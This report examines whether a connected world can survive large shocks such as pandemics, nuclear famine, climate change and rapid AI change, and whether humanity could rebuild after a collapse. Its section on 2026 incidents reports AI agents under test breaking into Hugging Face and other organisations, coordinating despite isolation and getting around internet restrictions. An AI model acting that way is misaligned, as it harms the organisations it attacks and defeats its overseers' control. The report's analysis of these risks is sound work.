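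Local shocks have been by far the more common kind. The economist Dave Donaldson and a colleague found that in colonial India, poor rains were much less likely to cause famine in districts that the railway had reached. Wealth also helps, because a rich country can pay people to stay at home during an epidemic or buy grain when its harvest fails. Researchers in one country can develop a vaccine for all the others, and a large connected world can support specialists that no small isolated society could.

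### COVID-19 as a test

COVID-19 spread through air travel to nearly every country within a few months. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, including those who died because hospitals were full. According to the International Monetary Fund, world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020. Economists had expected it to grow by about 3 per cent, so output was about 6 per cent lower than forecast.

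Recovery was fast by historical standards. World output grew by about 6 per cent in 2021 and passed its 2019 level, but remained almost 4 per cent below its pre-pandemic trend. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. The mumps vaccine, an earlier record for speed, had taken about four years. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year.

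Connections also failed in the ways pessimists expect. Dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies. Carmakers cancelled orders for computer chips early in the pandemic, could not get enough when demand returned, and built millions fewer cars in 2021. India was the main supplier to COVAX, a scheme to provide vaccines to poorer countries, but stopped exporting them when its own epidemic worsened. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

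These failures did not lead to a general breakdown, and electricity, water and food supplies kept working in most places. This is evidence for the optimists, because a serious shock to health, trade and work together did not cause the kind of runaway failure that Buldyrev's model describes.

However, epidemics can be far deadlier than COVID-19. Marani and colleagues put its death rate at 0.33 per thousand people a year, about a seventeenth of the rate in 1918, and estimate that an epidemic at least that deadly occurs about once in 59 years. They think COVID-19 might have been eight times as deadly without lockdowns and other restrictions, and put the chance of experiencing an epidemic that severe in a hundred-year lifetime at 38 per cent.

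COVID-19 also killed mostly older people, many of whom had retired. A disease that killed one in ten nurses, lorry drivers and power-station staff could keep the others at home out of fear, and the people who make the vaccine might stop working too. A connected world absorbed the moderate health shock of COVID-19, but that is weak evidence about how it would cope with a shock that stops essential workers from doing their jobs.

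### Famine after a nuclear war

A large nuclear war could harm food supplies everywhere at once. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports on modelling published in 2022 by a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years.

In the worst scenario, the United States, Russia and their allies explode 4,400 nuclear weapons over cities and industrial areas. About 360 million people die in the attacks, and 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere. Three or four years later, the world's main crops provide about 90 per cent fewer calories. Using the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, Xia's team calculates that 5.3 billion people would have no food by the end of the second year.

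The team assumed that all international food trade would stop and that farmers would keep feeding livestock half the usual amount of grain. It also assumed that each country would give as many people as possible just enough food to survive and everyone else nothing. If people also ate the food households now waste, the number without food would fall only to 5.1 billion.

Behaviour would matter much more after a smaller war. In one scenario, India and Pakistan use 500 weapons and crop calories fall by up to half. With no trade, 2.5 billion people would have no food. But if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone. In The Conversation's *Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people*, members of the team predict that exporting countries would instead suspend the food trade for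 several years.

The figures could be too high or too low. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere. But The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a “Limited” Nuclear War* points out that Xia's team left out radioactive fallout, damage to the ozone layer and economic disruption.

Xia's team also did not consider new ways of producing food. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues considered them in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, assuming the same 150 million tonnes of soot. Most of these researchers work for ALLFED, an organisation that promotes research on emergency foods. They found that with no trade and no adaptation, food supplies would meet 15 per cent of the world's minimum calorie needs, close to the result Xia's team got under similar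 assumptions. The table shows how this changes as people adapt.

| Adaptation | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and crops for animals and fuel go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, with people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also new sources of food | 68% | 109% |

The new food sources include seaweed, hardier crops, sugar from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. People would also have to build 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, an area more than half the size of India.

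Rivers and colleagues call this a best case because it leaves out continuing war, economic collapse and the loss of trade in fertiliser and seeds. Homer-Dixon would expect these failures to happen together. The table shows that enough food might be technically possible, but only if people can run a worldwide building programme and keep ships moving after the worst war in history. Governments restricted food exports in 2008 over a far smaller shock, so it would be unwise to count on the right-hand column. Even the left-hand column depends on working governments that can ration food.

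### The argument over "Climate Endgame"

If severity has a fat tail, researchers who study only likely outcomes will miss much of the expected harm. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to climate change in *Climate Endgame*. They argue that scientists know too little about warming of 3°C or more, and propose a research programme on whether it could cause mass death, worldwide collapse or extinction. They are more concerned about how heat could combine with famine, disease and war than about heat alone. For example, extreme heat could destabilise countries that have nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

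Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study catastrophic climate outcomes, but deny that these are neglected. They say scientific reports and public debate already give too much attention to catastrophic scenarios, especially RCP8.5, which assumes very high emissions. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and his co-authors maintain that catastrophic risks are neglected and plausible.

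Both sides may be right about different kinds of research. Climate scientists can model extreme emissions hundreds of times while hardly anyone studies what would then happen to trade, governments and food supplies. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, notes that scientists have narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, with the likely range now between 2.5 and 4°C. This makes the worst outcomes less likely, but the review adds that feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost remain uncertain.

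Another worry is that research on catastrophe could spread fear and hopelessness. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) raise it in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, and say that the research programme should involve communities in finding solutions. Kemp and colleagues reply in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) that democratic action and the study of extreme risks are compatible. Research on nuclear famine supports their reply. By modelling the worst case, Rivers and colleagues found specific measures that governments could prepare, such as agreements to keep food trade open and plans to convert paper mills to make sugar.

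## Artificial intelligence as a present test of pace

The debate over whether disruption can happen faster than societies adapt is now mostly about artificial intelligence. AI systems keep changing while governments, firms and schools decide what to do about them, so a plan for AI can go out of date within months. A plan for feeding people after a nuclear war, by contrast, will be about as useful in ten years as it is now.

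*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines why guests on a popular technology podcast disagree about existential risk. The researchers used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. In 82 per cent of the pairs, the conclusions were incompatible. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over present facts or values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle settle both questions. However, guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts.

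### Upheaval before the most dangerous systems

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI will change the world a great deal before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. World output has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Even a slow takeoff, doubling output in four years, would take growth of 19 per cent a year, faster than China grew at the height of its boom.

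He reasons that people will build very powerful AI before they build overwhelmingly powerful AI, and will put the weaker systems to work. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?*, an essay on the EA Forum, the world would then become very strange before there was any real danger of extinction. The society that faced the most dangerous systems might be better prepared than ours because it had practised on weaker ones, but it might also be in upheaval. The essay argues that a slow takeoff is likelier to end well, though not safer in every respect.

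Christiano is not certain of this, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. His opponent in that debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubts that the economy will give much warning, partly because regulation may keep AI out of large industries until it is far more capable than people. AI could also improve steadily for years without changing economic output much, in which case people would see the growing danger only in test results.

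MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a sharper change. They think it likely that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, once it can do the work of human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows many times faster, so AI's contribution in one year can be a poor guide to its contribution two years later. Suppose humans supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4 per cent a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing tenfold a year. Total effort rises by 13 per cent in the first year, 83 per cent in the second and more than 400 per cent in the third.

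To show what such a decade might be like, they imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening ten times faster. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

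If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, people would not think or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions would keep to fixed schedules. American regulators, for instance, held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. This unevenness matters because, if everything accelerated equally, the same history would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a decade to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The worry is rate-induced tipping, in which a system fails because conditions change faster than it can respond.

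The comparison probably overstates the problem because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, the same AI could advise officials and draft their rules. They also expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while drug development would still wait for slow experiments. Their case is strongest for decisions that people cannot hand over to AI, such as how rival states should share power, and they want governments to start on these now.

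### How small harms could add up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is the familiar one, in which a superintelligent system with the wrong goals causes a sudden disaster. The accumulative hypothesis needs no superintelligence. Many smaller harms wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She describes the process roughly as follows:

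1. Different AI systems cause separate local harms, such as fraud, faked news, job losses and errors in automated trading.
2. The harms spread through the links between institutions. A wave of faked news, for example, makes voters distrust a government that is trying to deal with unemployment.
3. They make one another worse. A government that fears unrest watches its citizens more closely, the citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
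4. Institutions lose the ability to correct their mistakes, and a shock they could once have absorbed brings several of them down together.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, too quickly for most workers to retrain. The world economy has split into rival blocs, and few people trust what they see or hear. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments busy with their own emergencies cannot cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

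This is mainly a version of the view that resilience wears away before a sudden break, though the job losses also happen too fast for people to adjust. The trigger matters less than the condition of the society it strikes. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses did not come close to ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as was clear when a COVID-19 outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere.

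Connection can explain why a breakdown would reach every country, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 is an awkward example for her because the world economy recovered quickly. Her scenario ends with war and failing infrastructure. She says recovery would be extremely hard but doesn't show what would prevent it over the following centuries. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing as an account of breakdown than of existential catastrophe.

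She also does not say how to measure the thresholds at which a society becomes fragile. One rough test would be whether countries are taking longer to recover from similar cyberattacks, market crashes or waves of false news.

### Losing influence without a crash

People could also lose control of their societies even if the economy keeps supplying them with goods. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers and obedient soldiers, so even a dictator cannot ignore everyone. If AI can do the work, earn the profits and police the streets, rulers and companies will lose many of their reasons to care what people want.

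A government funded by oil revenue does not depend on taxing its citizens, so it can give them less say, and it can use the oil money to keep the army loyal. AI could put many more governments in this position.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share under people's control falls from 90 per cent to 18 per cent. People now control twice as much as before, but less than a fifth of the economy. This is relative disempowerment, and people could not detect it from output or living standards. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. That would be a collapse by the basic-needs definition, even if total output were still rising.

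Using one institution to restrain another could still leave people with less influence. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence the government. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track people's influence directly, for instance by measuring the share of major business decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision.

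Relative disempowerment would be a phase shift without a collapse only if people could not reverse it by using less AI. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, proposes one reason why they might not be able to. People learn to solve unfamiliar problems by struggling with them, so if AI supplies the answers, they may lose the ability to adapt. Let z be a society's adaptive capacity, from 0 to 1, and s the amount of exploring and experimenting its people do. In Battu's main numerical example, capacity changes at the rate

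dz/dt = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first term is the capacity people build through practice. It contains z² because a society with few skilled people also has few teachers, so rebuilding is slow. The second term is the capacity people lose by not practising. Battu sets s at 0.85 without AI and assumes it falls to 0.25 at the heaviest AI use.

| Use of AI, from 0 to 1 | Stable high capacity | Threshold below which capacity drains away |
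|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.58 | None | None |

Past the last threshold, capacity falls towards zero, and people may not notice because familiar work still goes well. Giving up AI at that point restores capacity only if capacity is still above 0.05.

That last number makes the example less alarming. At the heaviest use of AI, capacity takes about 5.1 units of time to fall from 0.95 to 0.05. If completely unused skills halved every five years, the fall would take about 37 years, and people who changed course sooner could recover. Battu chose the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. The result reverses if AI helps people to explore, for example by suggesting rival explanations for them to test instead of giving a finished answer.

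### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would restrain it. In his view, they treat people as onlookers. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers later broke threshing machines. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over its use. Schubert similarly criticises sleepwalk bias, the habit of predicting disaster without allowing for people's efforts to avert it.

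Jedlička's criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries before collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because companies and countries that refuse to use AI may lose out to those that do. The machine-breakers' earlier resistance failed. But neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how strong resistance would be, so Jedlička is right that the outcome is more open than they suggest.

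Jedlička himself proposes that the social break could come before the technological one. A "social singularity" occurs when people's expectation of advanced AI becomes powerful enough to redirect its development. People who believe a machine takeover is near might elect a government that closes the data centres, or fight one another over whether to close them. The prediction of superintelligence could then keep it from being built, and society could change state in response to a technology that never arrives. Jedlička does not claim that this would end well, since a failed revolt could strengthen the companies and governments it was meant to stop.

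### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pessimists look at the wrong speed. In a summary of their three stages by Jotwell, a law review site, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool and reorganise their work around it. Companies can announce inventions every few weeks, but the speed of diffusion depends on how fast people learn, managers reorganise and regulators approve.

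Electricity is the classic example. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they put a small motor on each machine and redesigned the whole building. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the transformative effects of AI will likewise unfold over decades. If that is right, courts, schools and workers will have time to respond even if the models improve very fast.

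The critique *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Christiano also expects a gradual start. That is compatible with much faster change later, because AI, unlike electric motors, could help to design better versions of itself.

Slow diffusion also offers little protection against misuse. A criminal gang can use AI to do harm without waiting for the rest of the economy, even if a hospital needs ten years to adopt the technology safely. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of slow diffusion, recognise this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands are brittle because they depend on a single barrier, while resilience spreads the defences across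 society. If governments do not invest heavily in resilience now, they may later have to take extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a defence could work through adaptation, which means reducing the harm that AI does once it has spread. Developers can make an AI system refuse dangerous requests or limit who may use it, but these controls weaken as AI gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Eventually too many people will be able to build capable systems for anyone to supervise them all.

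One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to trick someone into giving access to its files. The company and the government can respond at three points:

- They can avoid some attacks by making staff details harder to find and punishing the people they catch.
- They can defend against the rest with better email filters, staff training, and a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval.
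- If the criminal still gets in, they can remedy part of the harm. The company might, for instance, have planted misleading documents among its files, so that a foreign buyer cannot rely on what it gets.

If each of three layers of defence stopped half of the harm that reached it, only an eighth would get through. But if the number of attacks doubled every four months, the harm would return to its original level within a year.

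The company therefore has to keep adapting, in a repeating cycle. First it identifies the risk, perhaps from staff reports and tests of new AI systems. Then it compares possible responses, for example by trying a new filter in one department. Finally, it introduces the best response everywhere, measures whether fewer attacks succeed, and starts again. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle, a narrower definition than the one used elsewhere in this report. If a cycle takes 18 months and criminals change their methods every six, each new defence will target a method they gave up a year earlier.

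Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can put solutions in place, and that some of the damage could be permanent. To gain time, they suggest that developers release new systems in stages, which slows the disruption, and that governments give defenders early access to the best AI, which speeds up the response. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account by a member of the same team, offers a hopeful precedent in road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But by then, cars had been common in rich countries for decades.

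The framework is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment. Bernardi and colleagues suggest avoiding a loss of control to AI decision-makers by limiting automation in certain posts, defending against it by requiring human approval of important decisions, and remedying it by removing harmful AI systems from their positions. The remedy works only if officials still have the authority and skill to do those jobs themselves, and Kulveit and Battu fear that officials will lose both.

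### Comparing the clocks

The usual measure of the pace of AI progress is growth in the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, including those in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and the AI company Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

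If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, a measure that doubles every four months grows 64-fold (2⁶) in that time. The result depends heavily on the estimated doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth during a two-year legislative process |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 13-fold |
| 4 months | 64-fold |
| 89 days | nearly 300-fold |

The trend is also getting harder to track. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best systems have reached that limit.

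A 64-fold rise in the time horizon does not mean a 64-fold rise in disruption. An insurance office whose claims take an hour each gains no more from an AI system that can handle 64-hour tasks than from one that can handle one-hour tasks, and it might have no use for one limited to half-hour tasks. A steady rise in the time horizon can therefore affect each kind of work suddenly and then hardly at all. A system that fails half the time may also be useless for some jobs, whatever their length.

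Even the doubling depends on the choice of scale. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Its September 2026 data show that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, over the same period in which METR's measure was doubling. Neither scale is the single correct one, and neither measures how much people have to change.

Adoption is much slower. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. A measure that doubles every four months would have quadrupled in that time. If the share kept rising by four points every eight months, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. These figures don't show how heavily each firm uses it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey,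 August 2026) found that among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

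The effects on employment are also uneven. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Other causes may explain part of the gap. If AI is the main cause, the optimists can say that most workers have kept their jobs, while Battu could reply that people learn the skills they will later need in junior jobs.

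Laws are slower still, though the delay sometimes comes after they pass. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a new law has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first of these rules will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The EU passed the postponement itself in about eight months, so it can legislate quickly when enough governments and companies want the same thing. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a law on the most advanced AI systems, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

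The relevant measure of pace depends on the danger. For jobs, it is whether workers can retrain as fast as AI is adopted, and the adoption figures suggest there is still time. For misuse, it is whether institutions' defences keep up with attackers' capabilities. Slow adoption can leave institutions more exposed to misuse, because a hospital that is slow to install AI may also be slow to install the defences that AI makes possible.

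### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press reports, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

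OpenAI then slowed down. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India (September 2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model.

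Optimists can see evidence of learning in these events. The July attack did limited damage, and within about five weeks OpenAI had found the cause and paused training at some cost to itself. Outside investigators then published what went wrong. The attack gave companies and regulators about as clear a warning as a survivable disaster can. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause within days.

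Pessimists can point out that the agents acted first and the company worked out what had happened a week later. Anthropic took longer, disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). OpenAI's new safeguards did not prevent another failure only 23 days after it restarted its largest training run. If each repair holds for a few weeks while the models keep improving, a company can fall behind even if it responds quickly every time.

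The incidents are good evidence that companies can stop training when they choose to. They do not settle the argument, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unnoticed or how much worse the next one could be. A company that stops alone may also fall behind its rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, but Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

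On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord came much faster than the EU's AI Act, but the Associated Press (September 2026) describes it as voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The next day the New York City Council heard from AI companies and people who had recently left them (KSAT, October 2026).

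This is some evidence for Jedlička's idea that fear of advanced AI can change how it develops before the feared systems exist. So far the change is small, since the pauses were temporary and the companies can leave the accord when they like. A harder test will come if an outside auditor tells a company to delay a valuable model while a rival is about to release its own.

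## Whether a collapse would be survived, and what it would do to later existential risks

A worldwide breakdown could kill more people than any event in history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if everyone died or the survivors' descendants could never rebuild. Few people have studied the question, and most of them expect neither outcome. They are less sure how long rebuilding would take, or whether the rebuilt world would be safer than ours.

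### The case that people would survive

The most detailed estimate comes from an essay by Luisa Rodriguez (2020) on the EA Forum. She supposes that nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and government, stop working for more than six months, and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation. The table shows her answers for three disasters.

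| Killed by the disaster | Left alive | Other damage | Extinction as a direct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, up to a decade of cold | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, more severe cold | Fairly unlikely |

The survivors would first live on the food left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez thinks this would last billions of people only several months to a year. She expects armed groups to fight over it and a large share of the survivors to die. But with fewer people, the remaining food would last longer. Stocks that could feed four billion people for six months could feed 200 million for ten years, if nothing spoiled. Rodriguez calls the time before the food runs out the grace period, because people could use it to learn to farm and fish.

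Learning to get food may be harder than it sounds. The more than 100 explorers of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Even if the disaster killed half of them and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, more than 50 million people would still know how to feed themselves. Others would have knives, lighters, plastic bottles and books. She checked a popular survival handbook and found in it nearly all the information that would have saved the explorers.

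A nuclear war would also spread radioactive fallout. Rodriguez starts from a 1983 estimate that 10,000 megatons of weapons would leave lethal fallout over about 30 per cent of the northern hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter of that explosive power, so she scales the area down to 7.5 per cent. Millions or even billions of people might live in that area, but much of the southern hemisphere would escape the lethal fallout.

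Rodriguez's strongest argument is that survivors would live in many separate places. If n groups each have a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is qⁿ. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45 per cent, but she doubts that such large groups would be that likely to die out.

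This argument depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others', as she acknowledges. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one cause, such as a lasting crop disease, would starve every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent however many groups there are. Her case is also weaker when very few people are left. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

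Rodriguez spent only a few hours on most of these questions and calls her work a first step. Her work also does not cover the possibility of a second disaster or centuries of stagnation. Her essay is good evidence that a collapse would not quickly kill everyone, but it does not show that humanity would be safe afterwards.

### How social collapse could turn a disaster into extinction

The economist Robin Hanson worries in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) that most deaths in a very large disaster would come from the social collapse that follows. A modern economy needs electricity, water, transport and medicine at once, so a long failure of any one can stop the others. Cooperation also depends on people expecting to deal with one another again. A judge who normally refuses bribes may take one to save his life. Thieves then expect to go free, and farmers stop planting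 crops they expect others to steal.

Hanson shows how much the danger depends on whether people differ in their ability to survive. Let T be the world's population and S the number a disaster would kill if the supply of people were unlimited. If everyone is equally vulnerable, a disaster with S equal to T kills everyone. If people differ in wealth, health, location and so on, he suggests that the number of deaths D might follow

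1/D = 1/S + 1/T

In a population of eight billion, a disaster with S equal to eight billion now kills four billion people. To leave only 100 people alive, S would have to be about 80 million times the population.

Hanson applied both versions to the sizes of past wars. If everyone is equally vulnerable, the chance of a war that kills all of humanity is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 9.5 per cent a century. If people differ as in the equation, the chance of a war that leaves fewer than 100 survivors is about 1 in 500,000 a year, or 0.02 per cent a century. There is no data to test which figure is closer, because no recorded war has killed most of humanity. The second version seems more realistic for wars, since people in Chicago and rural New Zealand would face very different dangers.

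Hanson's curve implies that, near the point of extinction, only one in fifty people who survived a disaster would also survive the collapse that followed. If a war left 4,000 people alive, the collapse would leave 80. Hanson assumes that humanity needs at least 100 people living close together, so a collapse could turn a survivable disaster into extinction. He acknowledges that the ratio is speculative, but it would not change Rodriguez's conclusion. Applying it to the 800,000 survivors in her worst case leaves 16,000, close to her own guess of tens of thousands.

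### Whether the survivors could rebuild industry

Survivors would have the remains of modern civilisation to build on. In a script summarising a chapter of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the video channel A Happier World imagines a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have modern tools, buildings and libraries, and some would probably be engineers or chemists. They could take surviving machines apart to learn how to make new ones. The channel concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it could take centuries.

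One of its examples is Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged nine-tenths of the buildings. But some trains were running within days, and the population recovered within a decade. This is weak evidence about a worldwide breakdown, because the rest of Japan could send food, workers and building materials.

Recovery from a few hundred people would be much slower. Hanson estimates that it would take up to 20,000 years once the survivors' population was growing as fast as that of early farmers, which doubled every thousand years. The early hunter-gatherer population doubled only every 250,000 years, so survivors who forgot how to farm, or had no seeds, could remain few for a very long time.

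The main physical obstacle is fuel. Miners have already taken much of the coal easiest to reach, and A Happier World warns that 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise without accessible coal. But Hanson thinks used-up resources would probably matter little, because economic growth does not seem to depend much on them. That is true of countries that can import what they lack, but it is less convincing for survivors with nobody to trade with.

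A better reason for optimism is that coal and oil have substitutes. Lewis Dartnell, author of the rebuilding guide *The Knowledge*, discusses recovery without much of either in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, a collection of interviews. Brazil already makes some of its iron with charcoal, and running water can turn mills and generators. Wood would also be far more plentiful, since 80 million people would have about 50 hectares of forest each, compared with about half a hectare per person now. Cutting and carrying wood would still take much more labour than digging coal from a thick seam.

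Metals would be less of a problem than coal. Coal is gone once people burn it, but the copper and steel in a ruined city would still be there, and they are purer than most ores.

Repeated collapses would make even good odds of recovery less reassuring. If civilisation has a 95 per cent chance of recovering from each collapse, its chance of recovering from fourteen in a row is about 49 per cent. The odds could also worsen each time, as people burn the remaining fuel and strip the old cities of materials. If the chances fell from 95 per cent to 85, 70 and then 50, civilisation would have a 28 per cent chance of recovering from all four collapses.

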